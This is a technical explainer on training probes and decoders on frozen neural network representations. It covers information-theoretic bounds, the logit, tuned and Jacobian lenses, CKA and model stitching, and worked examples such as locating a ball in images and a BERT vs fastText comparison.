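# Comparing the information in neural network representations with trained decoders

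## What does it mean to train a decoder on a frozen representation?

A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers between its input and its output, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. To find out what information these numbers contain, researchers train a *decoder*, a second and usually far smaller predictor that takes them as input and predicts a chosen *target*, such as a word's part of speech or an object's position in a picture. The original network is frozen, meaning that it doesn't change while the decoder is trained. A decoder whose target is a label or a number is usually called a *probe*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

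Decoders can also serve to compare two networks. Researchers train one decoder on each, with the same target, and see which predicts better.

### Two image models and a ball

For example, a researcher might want to know which of two models carries more information internally about the position of a ball in a picture. The researcher has 10,000 pictures, each 100 pixels wide and showing one red ball against a cluttered background. Model A was trained to name the main object in a photograph, and Model B was trained to match photographs with captions. Neither outputs the ball's position. The target is the ball's column, from 0 at the left edge to 100 at the right.

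Each model is a stack of *layers*. A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The list a layer computes for a picture is the picture's *representation* at that layer, written $r$ below. The last representation might have 768 numbers in model A and 1,024 in model B. The twelfth number in A doesn't correspond to the twelfth number in B, so comparing the two lists entry by entry isn't meaningful.

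The *head* is the part of the model that turns its last representation into its output, and it is trained together with the rest of the model. In model A, the head produces a score for each object name. The part below the head is often called the *encoder*.

To *freeze* a model is to fix all its weights, so that training the decoder changes only the decoder. Without freezing, the score would partly reflect what the model could become with more training, and this can change the score a lot. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) used a frozen encoder of CT scans to predict whether the kidney on one side was abnormal. The best linear probe scored 0.605, where guessing gives 0.5 and ranking the cases perfectly gives 1. That score measures what a linear probe could extract from the encoder as it was. When training could also change the encoder, the score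 rose to 0.840.

The researcher runs all 10,000 pictures through model A once, stores the 768 numbers for each, and does the same with model B. After that, the researcher no longer needs either model, and the remaining task is ordinary prediction from two tables of numbers.

The tables need splitting before training starts. For example, 6,000 pictures might go into the *training set*, which determines the decoder's weights, 2,000 into the *validation set*, and 2,000 into the *test set*. Some pictures are held back because a decoder can memorise the ones it is trained on. A linear decoder on model A has 769 adjustable numbers (a weight for each entry of the representation and one constant), so with only 500 training pictures it could in general fit any positions, even random ones. The validation set is used to choose between versions of the decoder, such as versions trained with different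 penalties on large weights. The best of many versions will have scored well on the validation set partly by luck, so the reported score should come from the test set, which had no part in the choice.

Names for these sets vary. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) used 50,000 labelled photographs to train a linear probe, setting aside a tenth of them to choose the penalty and then refitting on all 50,000. It reported accuracy on the collection's official "validation" pictures, which are the test set in the terms used here.

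### Linear decoders and MLPs

A *linear decoder* multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$\hat y = w \cdot r + b.$$

For example, if the representation is $r = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and the decoder has weights $w = (10, 4, 20)$ and constant $b = 30$, it predicts that the ball is at column $20 - 4 + 10 + 30 = 56$. If the target is a category, the decoder computes one such sum $s_k$ per category and turns the sums into probabilities with the *softmax* function, $q_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Sums of 2 for "left half" and 0 for "right half" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

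A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) puts at least one nonlinear layer in between:

$$\hat y = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 r + b_1) + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The difference shows up as soon as the target is not a weighted sum of what the representation holds. Suppose the only entry in $r$ is the ball's column $x$, and the target is the ball's distance from the centre of the picture. A linear decoder cannot get this right. Its prediction at column 50 always lies halfway between its predictions at columns 30 and 70, so if it gives the correct 20 at both of those, it also gives 20 at the centre, where the answer is 0. An MLP with two intermediate units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-50) + \mathrm{ReLU}(50-x)$, which for $x = 30$ is $0 + 20 = 20$ and for $x = 50$ is 0.

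The representation contained the distance in both cases, in the sense that it determined the answer, but only one kind of decoder could recover it. A *decoder family* is the set of functions that a decoder may learn. "All linear maps" is one family, and "all MLPs with two intermediate units" is a bigger one.

### Scores for numbers and scores for categories

When the target is a number, the usual score is $R^2$, which compares the decoder's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always predicts the average $\bar y$:

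$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here are invented predictions for four test pictures.

| Picture | True column | Decoder on A | Decoder on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The true columns average 50, and their squared distances from 50 add up to 2,000. The squared errors add up to 50 for the decoder on A and 800 for the decoder on B, so $R^2$ is $1 - 50/2000 = 0.975$ for A and $1 - 800/2000 = 0.6$ for B. A decoder that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that on new pictures scores below 0.

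In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated random points in a square and gave a small network 256 randomly chosen cosine functions of each point's coordinates. They trained the network so that a linear decoder could recover the two coordinates from its representation. When the representation had 1,024 numbers, the decoder's $R^2$ was 1.000.

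When the target is a category, the simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of test cases that the decoder gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number correct}}{\text{number of cases}}.$$

The target could be which of four equal-width vertical strips of the picture contains the ball. A decoder that predicts the correct strip for 1,800 of the 2,000 test pictures has an accuracy of 0.9. If the ball appears equally often in each strip, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 0.25.

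Accuracy ignores how sure the decoder was. The remaining measures don't, and their unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. The *entropy* of a target is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

For four equally likely strips, the entropy is $-4 \times \tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits, the same as for two fair coin tosses. If 70% of the balls were in the leftmost strip and 10% in each of the others, the entropy would fall to about 1.36 bits, because guessing "leftmost" would usually be right.

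*Cross-entropy* measures the uncertainty that remains once the decoder has made its prediction. It is the average, over test cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability $q$ that the decoder gave to the right answer:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(y_i \mid r_i).$$

If the decoder gives the correct strip a probability of ½, ½, 1 and ¼ in four test pictures, the costs are 1, 1, 0 and 2 bits, and the cross-entropy is 1 bit. Confident mistakes are expensive. A probability of 1/1024 on the right strip costs 10 bits. (Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing its figure by 0.693 gives bits.)

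*Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty that the representation allows in principle, with no limit on the decoder:

$$I(Y; r) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid r),$$

where $H(Y \mid r)$ is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who sees $r$ and can draw every possible inference from it. Suppose a representation settles which half of the picture the ball is in and nothing further. Two equally likely strips remain, so $H(Y \mid r)$ is 1 bit, and the mutual information is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

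No decoder can have an expected cross-entropy below $H(Y \mid r)$. The entropy $H(Y)$ minus the decoder's cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. If a decoder has a cross-entropy of 1.3 bits on the four strips, the representation carries at least 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 bits about them. It may carry much more in a form that this decoder family cannot extract. The information that the best decoder in a given family recovers is called *usable information*.

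### From fly neurons to network layers

Neuroscientists were fitting decoders to recorded activity long before anyone did it to artificial networks. Around 1990 Bialek, Rieke and colleagues, in *Reading a Neural Code*, recorded from a single motion-sensitive neuron of a blowfly that was watching a pattern jitter from side to side. They looked for the linear filter that best turned the neuron's electrical pulses back into the pattern's velocity, and they showed the reconstruction on a stretch of recording that they had not used to fit the filter. It followed the true motion well, and adding a nonlinear term made a negligible difference. The parts of the modern procedure are nearly all there. (Freezing came for free, since the fitting had no way to alter the fly.)

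In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) did the same with categories. They trained linear classifiers on activity from 256 recording sites in a brain area that monkeys use to recognise objects. On presentations not used in training, the classifiers picked the right one of eight object categories 94% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The researchers could also decode the object's position from the same population of neurons, though only coarsely. This is more surprising, because the area's responses to an object change little when the object moves. Hung and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on the information in the neurons, for the reason given above.

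*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the practice in machine learning back to this tradition. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), perhaps the first such studies of language appeared in 2015 and predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) is the starting point for image models. Alain and Bengio compared the layers of a single network, ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the representation at each of many depths, and trained it to predict the photograph's class, as ResNet-50 itself does. They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, and likened the probes to thermometers that take a reading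 without changing what they measure. Freezing the network also saved time, because it could process only about 100 pictures a second, but once they had saved its representations to disk, they could go through 6,000 a second.

The probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation pictures wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 57% about three quarters of the way through the network, and 31% after the last block. It fell steadily except for one small rise, from 76% to 77%, at a point where the network shrinks its image grid.

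Each layer computes its output only from the layer before, so by the *data processing inequality* it cannot add mutual information with the target. The pixels therefore hold at least as much information about the class as the last layer does. Alain and Bengio explained that a linear decoder can still do better on later layers because the layers change the form of the information. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold everything needed to answer "lion or no lion?", which is at most one bit, but a person facing a lion could not read them in time to react. A deep classifier ends in a linear head, so training pushes its last representation towards a form that a linear classifier can use, and the earlier layers turn out to go part of the way.

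That explanation also suggests that a target the network never learned to output need not become easier to read in deeper layers. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, the probe's score rose from 0.482 at the shallowest stage to 0.605 at the fourth, then fell to 0.570 at the fifth and deepest. Likewise, the last layer of model A may not be the best place to look for the ball's position.

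### The claim

Alain and Bengio compared layers within one network, but the same procedure can compare representations from different networks. This wider use assumes that if the same kind of decoder, trained in the same way on the same inputs, predicts a target better from representation A than from representation B, then A holds more *accessible* information about that target. The claim is limited to accessible information because, as the lion example shows, the representation with less total information can score better.

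Researchers already rely on this claim in both fields. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, neuroscientists fitted the same linear decoders to recordings from monkeys with and without training on objects, and found an object's vertical position 20.5% more decodable in the trained group. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares two image encoders for robot control, a case close to the ball example. The first encoder was trained with a prediction objective applied to the vectors that represent image patches, and the second with the objective applied to separate special-purpose vectors. Linear decoders trained to locate the centres of objects scored 0.939 on the first encoder's patch vectors and 0.577 on the second's. The second score has a spread of 0.193, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though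 its direction is fairly clear.

A tie is harder to interpret, because representations that score equally on one target can still differ in everything else. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) trained probes on five image encoders of different designs to predict continuous geometric quantities, and all five reached an $R^2$ of about 0.55. Yet the similarity between some of the encoders was as low as 0.41 on CKA, a standard index of how alike two representations are, where 1 is a perfect match.

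## Why can two models' own heads not be compared?

Models A and B from the ball example already have heads, but for most targets, such as the ball's column, those heads provide no score to compare. Researchers therefore need to collect labels and train decoders. Even when both models have a head for something close to the target, the heads may differ in what they output, in the units of their losses, and in how well they use the representation.

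### Different outputs and different units

A classifier with 1,000 classes has a harder task than one with 100, so 70% accuracy means different things for the two. A head that fills in missing pixels is measured by its error in colour values, not by accuracy. Changing the colour range from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies its squared error by 65,025.

Some losses are measured on a scale that depends on the model's own representation. A *world model* is a network that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it, and developers train some of these models to predict their own next representation. Halving every number in both the predicted and actual representations would cut the squared error to a quarter without making the predictions any better.

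Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, ran into the problem of units with five sizes of the world model TD-MPC2 on cheetah-run, a task in which a simulated animal has to run. TD-MPC2 has one head for the immediate reward and another for *value*, the total reward to expect from then on. The raw error of the reward predictions was only weakly related to how much reward each model went on to collect. The rank correlation was −0.30, where −1 would mean that a model with a larger error always collected less. Vakalis then divided each model's error by how much that model's own reward estimates varied across situations. This changed only the units, but the correlation became −0.90. Five models are a very small sample.

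### Loss per token and bits per byte

Language models all predict text, but they are still hard to compare because they divide it differently. They predict *tokens*, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, and each model family has its own *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into these chunks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) covers models with vocabularies from about 50,000 tokens (GPT-2) to over 250,000 (BLOOM). Giving every token equal probability has a loss of 15.6 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary and 17.9 with BLOOM's.

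Language models are usually scored by cross-entropy per token, which depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits "The ball is red." into 4 tokens with an average loss of 4 bits, while another splits it into 8 tokens with an average loss of 2 bits. The probabilities of the tokens multiply to give the probability of the sentence, so their losses in bits add up to 16 for both models. Both therefore give the sentence the same probability, $2^{-16}$, even though the second model's loss per token is half the first's.

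The remedy is to divide the total cost by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 q(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}{\text{number of bytes}} = \text{bits per token} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}.$$

The sentence has 16 bytes, so both models score 1 bit per byte. (The figure is very slightly too high for most models. A model could usually produce the same text from several different sequences of tokens, and the standard calculation counts only one of them.)

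Bits per byte makes the models' outputs comparable, which is enough to determine which model predicts text better. But it scores the whole model, including the head, on a single target, the text that comes next, so it can't be used to compare representations. For example, it doesn't measure whether the twelfth layer of one model holds more information about parts of speech than the twelfth layer of another.

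### How much of the score is due to the head?

Even if the outputs and units match, a head's score depends on both what the representation contains and how well the head extracts it.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, separated the effect of the head from that of the representation by putting different decoders on the same representation. They trained a small two-layer network on division modulo 97, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 96, and gave it an MLP head instead of the usual linear one. The MLP head got about 95% of the validation cases right, while a linear probe on the same representation got about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. Comparing this model with another through their own heads would therefore compare the heads as much as the representations.

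A linear head can also ignore part of its representation. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, split a representation $r$ into a part $r_\parallel$ that affects the output of a head with weight matrix $W$, and a part $r_\perp$ that does not:

$$W r = W r_\parallel + W r_\perp = W r_\parallel.$$

One of Chandrasekhar and Melnyk's image classifiers had 192 numbers in its last representation and a linear head for 100 classes. A 100-row matrix can respond to at most 100 independent directions, so at least 92 dimensions had no effect on the scores. The head's accuracy doesn't reflect any information in those dimensions, though a new decoder could use it. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk note that there may be none. On a different task, judging the orientation of surfaces in photographs, they found a weak association between the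 part of the representation that didn't affect the head's output and how hard each pixel would be for the finished model. One measure of this association, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.009 to 0.015 during training, and another stayed flat.

### Identical outputs from different representations

Each model has its own head, and researchers usually cannot get around this by running A's head on B's representation. If the representations differ in length, this is impossible. If they have the same length, the output is usually nonsense, because training fits each head to the way its own encoder arranges the numbers. This mutual fit is called *co-adaptation*.

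Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, worked out how much freedom the arrangement has. Let $r(x)$ and $r_*(x)$ be the last representations of two models for an input $x$, each with $d$ numbers, and let $W$ and $W_*$ be the weight matrices of their linear heads, without constants for now. The theorem makes two assumptions. The representations of the different inputs must span all $d$ dimensions, and both heads must have rank $d$, meaning that they ignore no direction. If the two models then give the same outputs,

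$$W_*\, r_*(x) = W\, r(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

there is exactly one invertible matrix $G$ such that

$$r_*(x) = G\, r(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W_* = W G^{-1}.$$

Since $W$ has rank $d$, it has $d$ rows that form an invertible square matrix $W_d$. The same rows of $W_*$ form a matrix $W_{*d}$, which is also invertible. (If some nontrivial combination of its rows were zero, the same combination of the rows of $W_d$ would give zero on every representation. Since the representations span the space, that combination would itself be zero, which contradicts the invertibility of $W_d$.) Equal outputs mean that $W_{*d}\, r_*(x) = W_d\, r(x)$, so $r_*(x) = G\, r(x)$ with $G = W_{*d}^{-1} W_d$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $W_* G = W$.

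Conversely, for any model and any invertible $G$, replacing $r$ by $Gr$ and $W$ by $WG^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged, because $WG^{-1}Gr = Wr$. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is therefore the same for every $G$. If the heads ignore some directions, as in the classifier with 192 numbers, the representations can differ in any way along those directions without changing the outputs.

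Lee and Kondor extend the result to heads with constants, where the second representation may also be shifted, and to softmax outputs. They also cover models whose outputs agree only roughly. If the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon^2$ in mean square, a linear map turns one representation into the other with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures the second head's weakest response to any direction. This guarantee is nearly useless if the head barely responds to some direction. These results apply to the last representation, and Lee and Kondor leave open whether similar ones hold for earlier layers.

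Suppose two models both output the ball's column $x$ and row $y$ perfectly. The first has the representation $(x, y)$, and its head outputs the two numbers unchanged. The second has the representation $(x + y,\; x - y)$, and its head computes half the sum and half the difference of its two inputs, which gives $x$ and $y$.

| Ball's true column and row | First representation | Second representation | First head on second representation | Second head on first representation |
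|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 70 | 20, 70 | 90, −50 | 90, −50 | 45, −25 |
| 60, 10 | 60, 10 | 70, 50 | 70, 50 | 35, 25 |
| 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 50, 0 |

Swapping the heads puts the first ball in row −50 or row −25, both outside the picture. For the column, the first head has an $R^2$ of about −7.7 on the second representation, far worse than always predicting the average, even though that representation determines the column exactly. Training a new linear decoder for the column on each representation gives weights $(1, 0)$ on the first and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ on the second, and both decoders predict columns 20, 60 and 50.

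The best linear decoder scores equally well on $r$ and $Gr$ for every target, including ones that neither head outputs, because a decoder with weights $w$ on $r$ makes the same predictions as one with weights $wG^{-1}$ on $Gr$. (A penalty on large weights can make the scores differ, because the two sets of weights may differ in size.) Lee and Kondor prove that this also holds for polynomial decoders of bounded degree.

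### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The same mismatch can arise between two layers of one model. Most language models are *transformers*, in which each layer adds an update to a vector:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The model rescales the last vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, its head, which gives one score, or *logit*, per token. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this head to earlier layers as well, in *interpreting GPT*:

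$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

This is the *logit lens*, which amounts to treating all later updates as zero. It worked surprisingly well on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. For the word after "GPT-3, an", for example, it decoded some earlier layers as "enormous" or "massive", which are wrong but sensible guesses.

The final head didn't have to work on GPT-2's earlier layers. As the post points out, a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. The rotation, an example of the matrix $G$ above, would lose no information, but the final head would produce gibberish on every layer except the last. nostalgebraist tentatively suggested that the head works on GPT-2 because adding updates to a running vector tends to keep its coordinates the same from layer to layer.

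The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last input word rather than a plausible next word. The lens was also biased. Averaged over a large body of text, it gave some tokens far more probability than the model's final output did, and others far less. This difference in average probabilities was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

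Their remedy was the *tuned lens*, which keeps the final head but puts a trained linear map, a *translator*, in front of it at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The model stays frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. Training starts from the identity map, so the lens begins as the logit lens, and runs for 250 steps. With GPT-2's 1,600-number vectors, training a whole new head for each layer would involve about 80 million weights per layer instead of 2.6 million, and Belrose and colleagues found that such heads often predicted worse.

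The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens on every model family tested, with up to 20 billion parameters, and it was much less biased. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible predictions at depths where the logit lens failed. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers, with modestly worse predictions. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, and their loss was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna.

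Later results are more mixed. *LatentLens* (2026) tried the tuned lens on the vectors that represent image patches inside language models. The share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of a language model with an image encoder and fell in the other three. In one pairing, it fell by 31 to 44 points in the late layers.

There is also a problem with the training goal. A lens trained to match the final output may jump to the final answer and miss the steps on the way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, reports this about the tuned lens and proposes the *Jacobian lens* instead. Its map is not fitted to the output. It is the average effect that a small change in a layer's vector has on the final vectors at the same and later positions in the text, measured over 1,000 prompts:

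$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t.$$

The Jacobian lens applies the model's normal head to $J_\ell h_\ell$. When $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. Anthropic's researchers found that the two lenses agree in the last layers and that the Jacobian lens still gives meaningful words at depths where the logit lens doesn't.

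Outside tests have produced conflicting results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Model size might explain the difference, since Anthropic worked with large production models, but this remains unsettled.

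None of these lenses solves the problem of comparing two models. Each turns a vector into words from its own model's vocabulary, and the tuned lens is trained to imitate that model's output, so two models' lenses have different targets. Researchers therefore use trained probes as an outside reference. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* modifies the Jacobian lens to work earlier in the network. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the modified lens instead of layer 14. To estimate how early any lens could find a concept, the post uses linear probes trained to tell ten concepts apart and takes the first layer with at least 99% accuracy. It describes this as a crude bound, and the modified lens found landmarks at an earlier layer than the bound.

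### Two world models compared through new decoders

One comparison in Vakalis's study, between LeWM and TD-MPC2, could not use the models' heads. LeWM, a world model trained from pixels, has no reward or value head, so nothing in it corresponds to the heads of TD-MPC2. Vakalis instead chose quantities that exist in the environment regardless of the model, namely the reward and the observations that cheetah-run supplies. For each model, Vakalis trained probes to predict these *observables* from the representation, using *ridge regressions*, which are linear decoders with a penalty on large weights.

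The test was how well each model predicts five steps ahead. Starting from a situation in a recorded run, the model computes a predicted representation $\hat z$ from the recorded actions. LeWM does so in one jump and TD-MPC2 in five single steps. The model also encodes what really happened five steps later, which gives $z'$. The probe $\phi$ for an observable is then applied to both:

$$e_\phi = \frac{|\phi(\hat z) - \phi(z')|}{\sigma_\phi},$$

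where $\sigma_\phi$ is the spread of $\phi(z')$ over all the situations, so that the units cancel. The reported error is the root mean square over observables and 1,552 starting points from 16 runs that Vakalis had held back.

LeWM's error was 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across three training runs. TD-MPC2's was 0.840, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.89. Assuming that nothing changes in five steps would give errors of 1.33 and 1.40, so both models had learned something about the dynamics.

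Vakalis repeated the comparison with MLP probes that had one layer of 64 intermediate units. Both errors went up, to 0.494 for LeWM and 0.997 for TD-MPC2, but LeWM's was still about half of TD-MPC2's. This suggests that LeWM's lower error isn't just due to linear probes suiting it better.

Because both $\hat z$ and $z'$ pass through the probe, a probe that decodes an observable badly can give similar wrong answers for the two and make the error look small. Vakalis therefore repeated the comparison on only the seven observables that the probes decoded well from both models ($R^2$ of at least 0.7). LeWM's error was 46% of TD-MPC2's on the full set and 40% on these seven, so badly decoded observables don't explain its lower error. The choice of TD-MPC2 version doesn't explain it either, since a version trained on many tasks scored 0.833.

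These numbers measure how well the models predict, not how much information their representations contain. TD-MPC2's representations could contain just as much information about the animal's current state even if the model is worse at predicting what comes next. The result also comes from only one environment and two models, so it gives little reason to prefer one kind of world model over the other in general, and Vakalis doesn't claim otherwise.

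### CKA and stitching

Another way to compare representations is to leave out the target altogether. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), the similarity index from the comparison of five image encoders, asks whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. Put the representations of $n$ inputs into the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. The linear version is

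$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA doesn't change if one representation is rotated, mirrored or uniformly enlarged. In the two-dimensional example it equals 1, because $(x+y,\, x-y)$ is a mirrored and enlarged copy of $(x, y)$.

Other invertible maps do change CKA. Suppose the ball's column and row vary independently and by the same amount. CKA is 0.71 between $(x, y)$ and $(100x, y)$, which has lost nothing and lets a linear decoder recover both coordinates. It is also 0.71 between $(x, y)$ and $x$ alone, which has lost the row. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ also leaves CKA unchanged, so it can't be used to determine which of the two holds more information.

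*Model stitching* uses a trained map, usually linear, to join the lower layers of one frozen model to the upper layers of another, then checks how well the combination performs. Belrose and colleagues, who trace the idea to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, report that a linear map plus a constant is enough to join independently trained models with little loss. The tuned lens is a stitch from a model's middle layer to its own head. Unlike CKA, stitching depends on which model comes first, but it tests only whether the first model supplies the information that the second model's upper layers use for their task. If that task is naming objects, the combination can name every object correctly even if the map has discarded the ball's position.

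Lee and Kondor used a similar map to transfer probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. They used unlabelled text to fit the map between the directions relevant to the probes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the sentiment probe scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral. The score for the probe that detects jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. Mistral may contain less information about jailbreaking, or it may contain the information in a form the map didn't carry over. Training a new probe on Mistral's own representation would help to tell which.

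## What quantity does a trained decoder measure?

A new decoder's score, like a head's, depends on both the information in the representation and how well the decoder extracts it. When the score is cross-entropy, a short calculation separates the two.

### Cross-entropy and the decoder's error

Write $p(y \mid r)$ for the true probability of the target value $y$ given the representation $r$. Nobody knows this probability, but the decoder supplies its own estimate $q(y \mid r)$. The cost of one prediction then splits in two:

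$$-\log_2 q(y \mid r) = -\log_2 p(y \mid r) + \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid r)}{q(y \mid r)}.$$

On average over all cases, $-\log_2 p(y \mid r)$ comes to $H(Y \mid r)$, the uncertainty that the representation leaves about the target. The other term averages to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities and the decoder's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_y p(y \mid r) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid r)}{q(y \mid r)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CE} = H(Y \mid r) + D.$$

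$D$ is never negative, and it is zero only if the decoder gives the true probabilities. (Since $\ln t \le t - 1$, the sum $\sum p \ln (q/p)$ is at most $\sum p\,(q/p - 1) \le 1 - 1 = 0$, and $D$ is this sum with its sign reversed, up to the unit.) Subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ gives the lower bound on mutual information:

$$H(Y) - \mathrm{CE} = I(Y; r) - D \le I(Y; r).$$

If a representation in the four-strip example shows only which half of the picture the ball is in, the true probabilities are ½ for each of the two strips in that half and 0 for the others. A decoder that gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a cross-entropy of $-\log_2 0.4 = 1.32$ bits, of which 1 bit is uncertainty that remains given the representation and 0.32 bits is the decoder's error. The bound on the mutual information is therefore $2 - 1.32 = 0.68$ bits, below the true value of 1 bit.

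Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this split to probes. A few months later, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged it as

$$\mathrm{CE} = H(Y) - I(Y; r) + D$$

and drew out what it means for reading a score. $H(Y)$ depends on neither the representation nor the decoder. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from an informative representation or from a decoder that has learned the task well, and the number alone doesn't settle which. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to use weaker decoders or stronger ones.

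Computing the bound also requires $H(Y)$. It is known exactly for the four strips, but the researcher may have to estimate it for a more complicated target. One way is to train a second predictor that doesn't see the representation and use its cross-entropy. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that the difference between the two cross-entropies is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information, because each cross-entropy is higher than the entropy it estimates by an unknown amount.

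### Two bounds in the wrong order

Suppose the decoder on model A gives a bound of 0.7 bits and the decoder on model B a bound of 0.6. A holds at least 0.7 bits and B at least 0.6, which is compatible with B holding more. The exact relation is

$$I(Y; r_A) - I(Y; r_B) = (\mathrm{CE}_B - \mathrm{CE}_A) + (D_A - D_B),$$

and researchers can measure only the difference in cross-entropy.

Pimentel and colleagues found a case where trained decoders are known to rank two representations in the wrong order. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector. The decoders predicted the word's part of speech, and their results ranked fastText above BERT. But as long as no two of BERT's vectors coincide, BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. BERT's vector must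 therefore contain at least as much information about any target as the fastText vector does.

For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of different shapes and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT still scored lower than fastText in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the entropy of the target was 3.03 bits, and the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits from BERT and 0.23 from fastText, so the lower bounds on the information were 2.67 and 2.80 bits. Since the true difference cannot favour fastText, the decoder on BERT must have had the larger error, by at least 0.13 bits if we ignore sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data. The gaps were small in all six languages, but so were most of BERT's leads in the other five, the largest of which was 0.27 bits in Korean.

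### The data processing inequality

A better decoder has a smaller $D$, and with perfect decoders both bounds would equal the mutual information. Even then, the result would be useless for many networks.

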